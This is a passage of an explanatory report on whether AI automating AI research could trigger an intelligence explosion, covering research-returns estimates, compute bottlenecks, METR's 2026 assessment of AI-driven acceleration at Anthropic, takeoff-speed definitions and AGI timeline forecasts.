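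Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson were more confident in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They drew on evidence from several areas of machine learning and computer science, and measured research effort by the number of human researchers. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts r above 1. They argued that the first AI systems able to take over all of AI development could therefore create far more advanced ones within months, without additional chips. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also finds that the loop could overcome diminishing returns, but describes the evidence as "preliminary and sometimes mixed". That seems fair, because the central estimates for machine learning favour acceleration, while Stockfish, the most carefully measured case,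 leans against it.

Applying any of these figures to an automated company is also problematic, because human research teams grew gradually over the periods studied, whereas a company with automated researchers might multiply its workforce a thousandfold in a short time. Under the model's assumption that λ stays the same however many researchers there are, a large enough workforce could make progress arbitrarily fast.

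Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that progress could still be held back because some research steps have to wait for earlier ones. Trammell is the head of economics at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. He gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. In AI research, many of the calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments side by side, but they don't make any single experiment finish sooner.

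Trammell therefore adds a limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Better tools for dividing and coordinating the work can raise this limit. If it rises as fast as the research workforce, the usual conclusion about r holds. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still occurs, but a slower one. If it rises more slowly than both, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it climb indefinitely. With this limit, an r above 1 would no longer be enough to predict an explosion from software alone, though an r below 1 would still rule one out.

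AI systems that do research may be easier to coordinate than human researchers, since a new copy starts with all the information the others have. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping. Such experiments could be quite cheap, and he says the question has barely been studied.

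### Whether more researchers can make up for scarce chips

The usual estimates of r include the number of researchers but not the chips they used. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that growth in the computing power available for experiments may explain part of the progress in software. If it does, the estimates overstate how much the researchers contributed, and a company that adds AI researchers without adding chips will improve its software more slowly than the estimates imply.

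How much more slowly depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers become 10% more expensive relative to computing power. If companies respond by using 20% more computing power per researcher, the elasticity is about 2, and the two are good substitutes. If they use only 5% more, it is about 0.5, and each input is of limited use without the other. At an elasticity of zero, research needs the two in a fixed ratio.

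A standard formula shows how much this matters. In it, σ (sigma) is the elasticity, K is the computing power for research and L is research labour, with both inputs given equal weight:

effective research = (½ K^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. The table shows what happens when labour grows enormously and computing power stays the same.

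| Elasticity | Effective research with 1,000 times the labour | With 1,000,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 2 times | about 2 times |
| 1 | 32 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 266 times | about 250,000 times |

At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of extra labour can do much more than double the pace of research. If a company had a million brilliant AI researchers and too few chips, most of them would be waiting to run their experiments.

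Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how the elasticity affects the loop. If it is above 1, the condition that r must exceed 1 still applies. If it is exactly 1, only labour's share of the research effort counts towards the loop. With equal weights, the λ of 0.6 in the accelerating example would fall to 0.3, below the β of 0.4, and the loop would fade. If the elasticity is below 1, software can explode only if ideas get easier to find as it improves. In that case, human researchers alone could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

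They then tried to measure the elasticity by looking at how four companies changed their mix of chips and people as the relative prices changed. The companies were OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese firm DeepSeek. There were 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. For each, they estimated the number of staff, their wages, the cost of renting chips and the computing power used for research.

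Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. In their basic version, Whitfill and Wu took this to mean that chips can easily replace people, with an estimated elasticity of substitution of 2.58 (standard error 0.34). If that is right, a shortage of chips would not prevent a software explosion.

But the companies were also building much larger models. Researchers may learn little about a model from experiments on one a thousandth its size, so they may need ever more computing power for each informative test. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version in which the scarce input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The cost of such an experiment rose faster than wages, even though each unit of computing power got cheaper. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10,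 with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity near zero implies that additional researchers would achieve almost nothing without additional large experiments.

The basic version uses somewhat better data. However, if it were correct, the estimated elasticity should not have changed when Whitfill and Wu accounted for the size of the companies' models, and it changed enormously. The second version has a more serious data problem. They had no figures for research computing power at most of the companies, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They therefore assumed that the number of large experiments stayed constant, which is one of the things they needed to measure. They accept that this estimate could be badly wrong.

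The data are rough and cover very few companies, so neither result should change anybody's mind very much. The work is more useful for showing that outsiders would need to know how much companies can learn about large models from small experiments. If AI systems turned out to be much better than human researchers at learning from small experiments, the shortage of chips would matter less. AI companies probably already have a good idea of how well these experiments predict the behaviour of large models, but governments would have to ask them for that information.

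### Chips, factories and experiments in the physical world

A company could also overcome a shortage of chips by using AI to design better ones for existing factories, or to help build more factories and the machines inside them. Both loops are slower than the software loop because they involve manufacturing. The chip production loop is the slowest because it also needs construction sites, equipment and raw materials.

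Growth in computing power can sustain software progress that would otherwise fade. In the fading example, with a λ of 0.4 and a β of 0.6, efficiency grows more and more slowly if the number of chips stays the same. But if computing power doubles every year, efficiency will eventually double every six months. If AI also raises the growth rate of computing power over time, the growth rate of efficiency will rise too, even though r is below 1. An r below 1 therefore rules out an explosion in software alone but not one that includes chips.

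*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which progress in each sector makes research in the others more productive. The model also includes an economic loop, in which a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth in the model becomes explosive if these loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In the paper's simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5% of research elsewhere, and the model reaches a singularity within six years.

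Bottlenecks do not change this result as long as AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. That is a strong assumption, because the remaining tasks may well be the hardest to automate. The simulation is also simple and calibrated to recent trends in AI, so the six years are better read as an illustration than as a forecast. Still, it suggests that critics who find a bottleneck in one sector need to ask whether progress in another could relieve it.

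Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that experiments will keep progress slow. Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, says a more intelligent scientist chooses better hypotheses to test but still has to wait for each test to finish. In his model, a scientist has a certain chance of picking the best available hypothesis and otherwise picks one at random. If that chance is 90% for a superintelligent scientist and 10% for an ordinary one, the superintelligent scientist can be at most nine times as fast, and only if nearly all the available hypotheses are useless. If half of them are productive, the ordinary scientist often picks a productive one by luck, and the superintelligent scientist is only about 1.7 times as fast.

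Luuk also simulated research in which each test took either 1 or 100 units of time. Intelligence reduced the number of wasted tests but not the time each one took, so even a perfect scientist who always chose the best hypothesis needed about 9 units with the fast tests and about 900 with the slow ones.

The limit of nine comes from the assumption that an ordinary scientist finds the best hypothesis one time in ten. If the true figure were one in a thousand, the limit would be 900. The model's scientists also can't invent a faster test, replace it with a computer simulation or run hundreds of tests at once, all of which a superintelligent scientist would surely try. Luuk's more general point is harder to dispute. Some processes, such as the effect of a drug over several years, take time that thinking can't shorten, and a simulation can be trusted only after somebody has checked it against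 the real thing.

How much the need for experiments slows an intelligence explosion depends on the field. Luuk accepts that trial and error can be much faster in purely digital work, and most experiments in AI software are digital. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than particle physics or drug development. The need for physical experiments is therefore a weak obstacle to AI improving AI software, where the main delays come from training runs and scarce chips. It is a much stronger obstacle to developing new ways to make chips and most of the weapons a government might hope to get from a superintelligent AI.

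## How much AI already speeds up AI research

The estimates of r discussed so far come from periods when people did nearly all the research. By 2026, staff at the leading AI companies were handing part of it to AI, so researchers could begin to look for the feedback loop directly. The most detailed evidence concerns Anthropic, which let METR examine its internal data between 12 August and 29 October 2026. METR published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

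METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. But people still ran the research, and AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

### What METR measured

METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the project and held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints METR's list of the data it examined, which included test scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, gains in the efficiency of training methods, and spending on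 AI agents. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

The main measurement is METR's comparison of how fast Anthropic's models gained points on AECI before and after October 2025. AECI is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into a single number. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform*, a forum post by the pseudonymous dprkay (2026), gives the recent trend as about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

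The result depends a good deal on the method. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choice of analysis, and that METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggested that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to the tests than its rivals' models are. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

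Three of the models were unreleased, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training them between July and October 2026. They make a large difference to the trend. Without them, thezvi notes, one could argue that capability jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. When dprkay redrew METR's chart with such a jump, progress afterwards was still 1.63 times as fast as before. This quick analysis uses very few points, but it suggests that part of the apparent doubling could come from one unusually capable family of models. A feedback loop should keep raising the pace, which a single jump would not do.

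### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Anthropic's use of computing power grew, but METR is confident that this growth had not accelerated. Steady growth can sustain a steady pace of progress, but it doesn't explain why the pace doubled. A burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, and METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. But Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that such causes can't explain why the acceleration lasted. METR guessed that AI now accounts for about 80% of it. If the pace has doubled, that means AI has added about 80% to the original pace and everything else about 20%.

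METR reached this figure partly by elimination, so it could be wrong if METR overlooked another cause. For example, a new kind of model can change the trend by itself. Epoch AI found strong evidence that progress on three of four measures of capability had sped up since 2023, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their capabilities jumped once and then improved two to three times as fast as those of other models.

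*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary, also gives METR's general reason to doubt that progress would accelerate. Research meets diminishing returns and depends on growing computing power, so a marked acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input. The labour of AI assistants is an obvious candidate, since Anthropic had far more of it in 2026 than a year earlier.

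Anthropic's staff believe that AI helps them by much more than a factor of two. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the gain that staff had reported a few months earlier with an older model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person is not a gain for the whole company. If AI makes someone 12 times as fast at half of a project and no faster at the other half, the whole project goes only about 1.85 times as fast. The polls could therefore be accurate and still fit METR's estimate.

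Staff estimates of the speed-up could also be badly wrong. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Experiments are more reliable in principle, but they have also become difficult to run. For a study that began in August 2025, METR (2026) recruited 57 software developers and paid them $50 an hour. It found that the experiment was missing some developers and tasks for which the speed-up could be much higher, so it decided to redesign the study.

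Kwa (2026), writing for METR, estimated the speed-up from the amount of code instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, but Kwa calculated that under standard economic models, coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could achieve. His calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful because AI can easily produce long-winded code. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

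The evidence is more consistent on how staff use AI. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a similar account in an essay on 30 November. He wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to soon, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches.

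### Redactions and other limits

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Their agreement let METR disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and some of the most important findings did. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal.

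Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this decision in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show others how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions also prevent foreign governments from testing METR's conclusion, so those inclined to distrust an American company have little reason to change their minds.

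The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at research that requires judgement about what is worth trying. METR also says that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025, which serves as the baseline, may have been unusually slow. If the company's normal rate were 20 points a year rather than 15, the present rate of 29 would be a speed-up of only about 1.45 times. METR also lists reasons why its estimate could be too low. Some growth rates seemed to have risen further in recent months, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' practical effects.

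### Why Anthropic's own figures seemed lower

Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

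In September Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that its AI model, Claude, "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, but the company said it had not found a sustained twofold acceleration. The share of work Claude leads is different from how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude also assists with work that people lead, so the total speed-up could be much larger, but it can't be calculated from the 26% alone.

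Later estimates also covered more recent models. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, estimated a speed-up by a factor of at least 1.5. The documentation for another model, Haiku 5.5, put it at 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The change from "not yet by a factor of 2" to "around twice" is therefore smaller than it sounds, since it comes partly from new data and partly from describing a number close to two as either below two or roughly two.

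The wording matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats two years of progress in one year as a warning threshold. Rodriguez explains that by the time the company reaches this threshold, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the policy.

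With a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, neither side can show whether the true figure is 1.9 or 2.1. Such an imprecise measure makes an exact threshold hard to enforce even when the company and its evaluator share the same data, and enforcement would be much harder between two rival governments.

### Evidence from less tidy research

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

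Research that begins with an open question seems to be harder for AI agents. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind that work rejected both results. The experiment covered only two cases, and companies have since built stronger models. Still, it shows that an agent can do the parts of research that are easy to specify without producing a result that experts accept.

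Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap is general. Test designers need tasks that a machine can mark as a success or failure, so they leave out much of the mess of real work. Naam compares forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At OpenAI, the length of the real tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's time horizon predict, and far more slowly than in *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates its own development. In September, Naam had described OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

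This is good evidence that test scores don't directly measure what AI can do in a laboratory, but it is weaker evidence against METR's finding. Progress can fall short of an aggressive forecast and still be faster than it was two years ago, and a few months is a short period to judge a trend. Naam also uses little or no data from Anthropic, because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. METR's claim covers only well-specified tasks, so Naam and METR could both be right. If they are, the loop may currently be strong in programming but weak in choosing research questions, and progress will depend increasingly on the people who choose them.

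### Why a twofold speed-up is not an intelligence explosion

A single doubling of the pace does not show that the pace will keep rising, as it would in an intelligence explosion. If Anthropic's models go on gaining 29 points a year, they will gain 87 points in three years, compared with 45 at the old rate. Progress would be faster than before, but its pace would be constant. METR mainly compares one period before October 2025 with one period after it, which can reveal a change of pace but provides much weaker evidence about whether the pace is still rising.

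Anthropic's computing power was also growing throughout, so METR's result does not show how fast the company would improve its models on a fixed stock of chips. That is the rate that matters for an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) says he is now much more confident that AI will soon take over AI research completely, because it is already better at this work than he had realised and is improving faster. He is only moderately more confident that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence.

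Davidson explains the difference by describing a feedback loop. A better model supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort and so produces a better model. He thinks METR's report provides strong evidence about how much labour better models supply, because a moderate improvement in the models led to a large increase in the useful work they did. The report provides less evidence about how much capability each unit of research effort produces. Some recent progress came from methods that made AI easier to improve, such as reinforcement learning, but if AI labour caused most of the acceleration, these methods explain only a little of it.

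The effect of extra labour on total research effort is the hardest part to judge, because it depends on chips. Davidson argues that the doubling rules out the strictest version of the chip bottleneck, since labour accelerated and computing power did not. But a milder bottleneck could still appear later. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and chips were 0.5, for example, a company's research might speed up almost twofold before more AI researchers hardly helped. The current evidence fits that case about as well as it fits the early stage of an explosion.

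METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. That is evidence for further acceleration, but METR changed its view of the possible bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and says it is not confident in its assessment. Anthropic also redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't judge how thorough it was. Davidson concludes that it "could go either way". He adds that fully automating AI research would make progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration, which he thinks would already be too fast for people to handle.

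### Measurements that would show an explosion beginning

Repeating METR's measurement every few months would be the simplest test. If the speed-up rose from 2 to 3 and then to 5 while computing power kept growing at the same rate, a feedback loop would be the most natural explanation. If it stayed near 2, AI would have given research a large but limited boost. Evaluators would also need to measure efficiency gains on a fixed amount of computing power, because rapid growth in the number of chips could hide a slowdown in software progress.

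A company could measure AI's contribution more directly by giving some teams its newest model and similar teams an older one. If each new model increased the first group's lead by more than the last one had, the loop would be getting stronger. Anthropic has adopted a rule that could be a modest first step. Tech Trenches reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. This lengthens the generation time by at most two weeks, but the wait is probably too short to reveal much about the model's contribution. Only Anthropic can see whether its staff comply.

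Evaluators could also count the important advances in training that AI makes without human help, and ask experts to judge its work on questions that have no answer key. These measures would be less precise than test scores, but they would cover the work that people still do, which could become the main bottleneck.

Public models are a poor basis for estimating how much AI speeds up AI research. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' AI research abilities are also getting harder to measure, and companies keep more capable models for their own use. Outside evaluators therefore need regular access to companies' internal data. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, and Anthropic finished training at least one new model in that time.

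## How fast forecasters expect the change to be, and why many doubt a singularity

Forecasters would benefit from better measurements of today's research speed, but they would still have to judge how fast a takeoff from human-level AI to superintelligence would be. They measure takeoff speed in several ways, so two people who both predict a "slow" takeoff may expect very different futures.

### Three measures of takeoff speed

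In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one lasts months or years, and a slow one lasts decades or centuries. He thought governments could adapt to a slow takeoff but would have almost no time to respond to a fast one.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano used the world economy instead. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, so a doubling now takes about 23 years. Output could therefore double in four years, double again in the fifth, and still fit Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff. He expected something like this because somebody would build slightly weaker AI before very powerful AI, and the weaker systems would already be changing the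 economy.

Other writers ask whether progress is continuous or jumps far above its earlier trend in a single step. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the old rate. When the group searched the history of technology, it found only ten jumps that equaled more than a century of progress, including the first nuclear weapons.

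A continuous takeoff can still be fast. If a capability grows by 1% a day, it never jumps suddenly, but after a year it will be about 38 times its starting level. A government watching the trend would get some warning, but perhaps only a few months. Christiano's measure could also miss a takeoff in progress. If a company kept its best models for its own research, they could improve enormously before world output changed much.

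### When AGI might arrive

Most well-known forecasts are about when AGI will arrive. How quickly it improves after that is a separate question, as Davidson stressed after METR published its assessment. AGI could arrive in 2030 and improve slowly, or arrive in 2060 and set off an intelligence explosion within months.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus predict when the first general AI system will be publicly announced. It must pass a range of cognitive and robotics tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the median forecast in February 2025 as mid-2030. By July 2026 the median was October 2032, although AI had improved a great deal in the meantime. Some forecasters may expect the robotics tests to take longest to pass, since an easier question on "weakly general" AI, which has no robotics test,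 had a median of August 2028.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute defined AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming they would, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

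AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. It asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. It asked others the same question about every occupation, and their forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two questions mean nearly the same thing, and the 69-year gap between the forecasts suggests that few of the researchers had a precise date in mind.

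The shortest of these timelines come from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*. It forecasts narrower milestones, such as the "automated coder", which exists when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved its head Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

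The group had based these forecasts on METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what length of task corresponds to an automated coder. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead therefore added a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). They assumed that the extra speed doubles at regular intervals, so that a programmer might go from 1.25 times the normal speed to 1.5, then 2, then 3. Their timelines became slightly shorter.

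| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
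| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, about 1,900 forecasters | July 2026 | General AI, with robotics | October 2032 |
| Metaculus, about 1,800 forecasters | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | August 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 |

Much of the gap between the 2028 and 2050 forecasts exists because they are for different milestones. A forecaster could expect an automated coder in 2028 and still doubt that AI will beat the best lawyers, teachers and managers before the 2040s.

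### What forecasters expect after AGI

AI Impacts also asked researchers about an argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI does nearly all research and development and the resulting feedback loop makes technological progress more than ten times as fast in under five years. In 2023, slightly more than half of those who answered gave the argument about an even chance or better of being broadly correct.

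However, in the group's 2022 survey, the median researcher gave only a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at all professions within thirty years of reaching human level. A researcher can hold both views, because technology could speed up before machines are far ahead in every profession. But if the second answer is right, a takeoff that is slow in Bostrom's sense is still quite possible.

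In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated the size of an explosion driven by software alone. Starting from the point where AI has completely taken over AI research, they combined estimates of the initial speed-up, the returns to research and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They thought it about 60% likely that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress (the time between GPT-4 and the models of early 2026) into less than a year, and about 20% likely that it would compress more than ten. These probabilities are informed guesses run through a simple model, but they show that someone can think an explosion is likely and still expect it to slow down.

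*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts more broadly that advanced AI will probably produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. AI labour is still a small part of the total, so this growth has little effect at first. Once AI labour rivals human labour, total research effort will grow at closer to the AI rate. This could happen without a mathematical singularity, but only if experiments and factories keep up with the cognitive labour.

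### What past growth suggests

The economist Robin Hanson compares AI with earlier changes in the growth of the world economy. In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), he estimated that output doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years after the industrial revolution. Growth became about 280 times as fast with farming and another 60 times as fast with industry. Another speedup of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

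Hanson therefore accepts that growth could be rapid, but he doubts that a single AI project could leave everyone else behind. He argued about this with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias* in 2008. Farming and industry spread through trade, imitation and a huge number of small inventions. Hanson asked why one team's AI should improve faster than the rest of the world put together, when its rivals could copy it, buy from it or hire away its staff.

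Yudkowsky replied that both of Hanson's transitions left the human brain unchanged. A machine that redesigned its own thinking would change what had driven all earlier growth, so past growth rates were the wrong comparison. He pointed instead to human evolution, where fairly modest changes to an ape's brain led to farming, science and cities. He expected one project with the right insight might go far beyond everyone else in weeks or less.

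Both have been partly right so far. Several companies have stayed close together at the frontier, and they have needed enormous amounts of money and hardware, as Hanson's view would suggest. But he had also praised Cyc, a project whose staff entered common-sense facts by hand, and general learning methods running on more computing power have far outperformed that approach. Hanson's outside view also rests on only two transitions, too few to say much about a third.

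For much of history, world economic growth sped up as the population rose, roughly as in Kremer's model of people and technology. This pattern seems at first to support a singularity. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) fitted a model of this kind to thousands of years of data and found a median date of 2047 for infinite output. Roodman took the infinity as a sign that the model was leaving something out.

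The pattern had already broken down. World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%, because richer families chose to have fewer children. World output also grew more slowly after that decade. This is a good reason to distrust any extrapolation that ends in infinity, including one for AI.

Davidson gave the best reply in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). In the past, more output led to more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke when families became smaller. If AI can do research, a richer economy can build more AI workers without needing people to have more children. Growth could then speed up again, but this argument assumes that AI can replace human researchers almost completely.

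In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of this in national accounts. He reasoned that if computers were about to drive explosive growth, several trends should already be visible, such as accelerating growth in productivity and wages and a rising share of income going to the owners of capital. Most of the trends he tested for had not appeared. Capital's share of income was rising, but so slowly that a singularity would be about a century away.

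His tests would work well for a gradual change across the whole economy, but they would probably detect a software explosion late, because one could be well under way inside a few companies before it affected national productivity. A similar test inside an AI company would give an earlier signal. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), many OpenAI employees use AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day, far more than even a very well-paid researcher earns. By that measure, machines are already replacing labour as the main input at OpenAI, or at least as the main cost.

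### Reasons to expect ordinary progress

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will change the world as electricity and the internet did, over decades, because organisations have to rebuild their work around such technologies. They also distrust test scores. GPT-4 did very well on the American bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions.

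*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) groups views like this under a "replacement doctrine", which predicts that AI will take over many human tasks without overturning the economic and political order. Its supporters include optimists and pessimists, and some expect AI to automate nearly all human work.

Slow adoption is a weak objection to the self-improvement loop, because an AI company can give a new model to its own researchers on the day it finishes training, without waiting for a regulator or for a hospital to change its procedures. Narayanan and Kapoor have a better argument about research itself. They note that the number of AI papers doubles in less than two years, but that researchers crowd around popular ideas and neglect unfashionable ones. A large population of similar AI systems doing research might do the same.

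Ord expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027 onwards, as he wrote in a discussion of his essays on AI and computing power. Part of his reasoning concerns reinforcement learning, which produced many of the recent gains. When reinforcement learning used 1% of a training budget, a company could do ten times as much of it and spend only 9% more in total. Once it uses half of the budget, another tenfold increase makes the whole budget 5.5 times as large, and companies can't keep paying for increases like that for long.

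New data from OpenAI count against this forecast because they show rapid progress in pretraining, an earlier stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91.

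*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months at the new rate, compared with well over two years at the old one.

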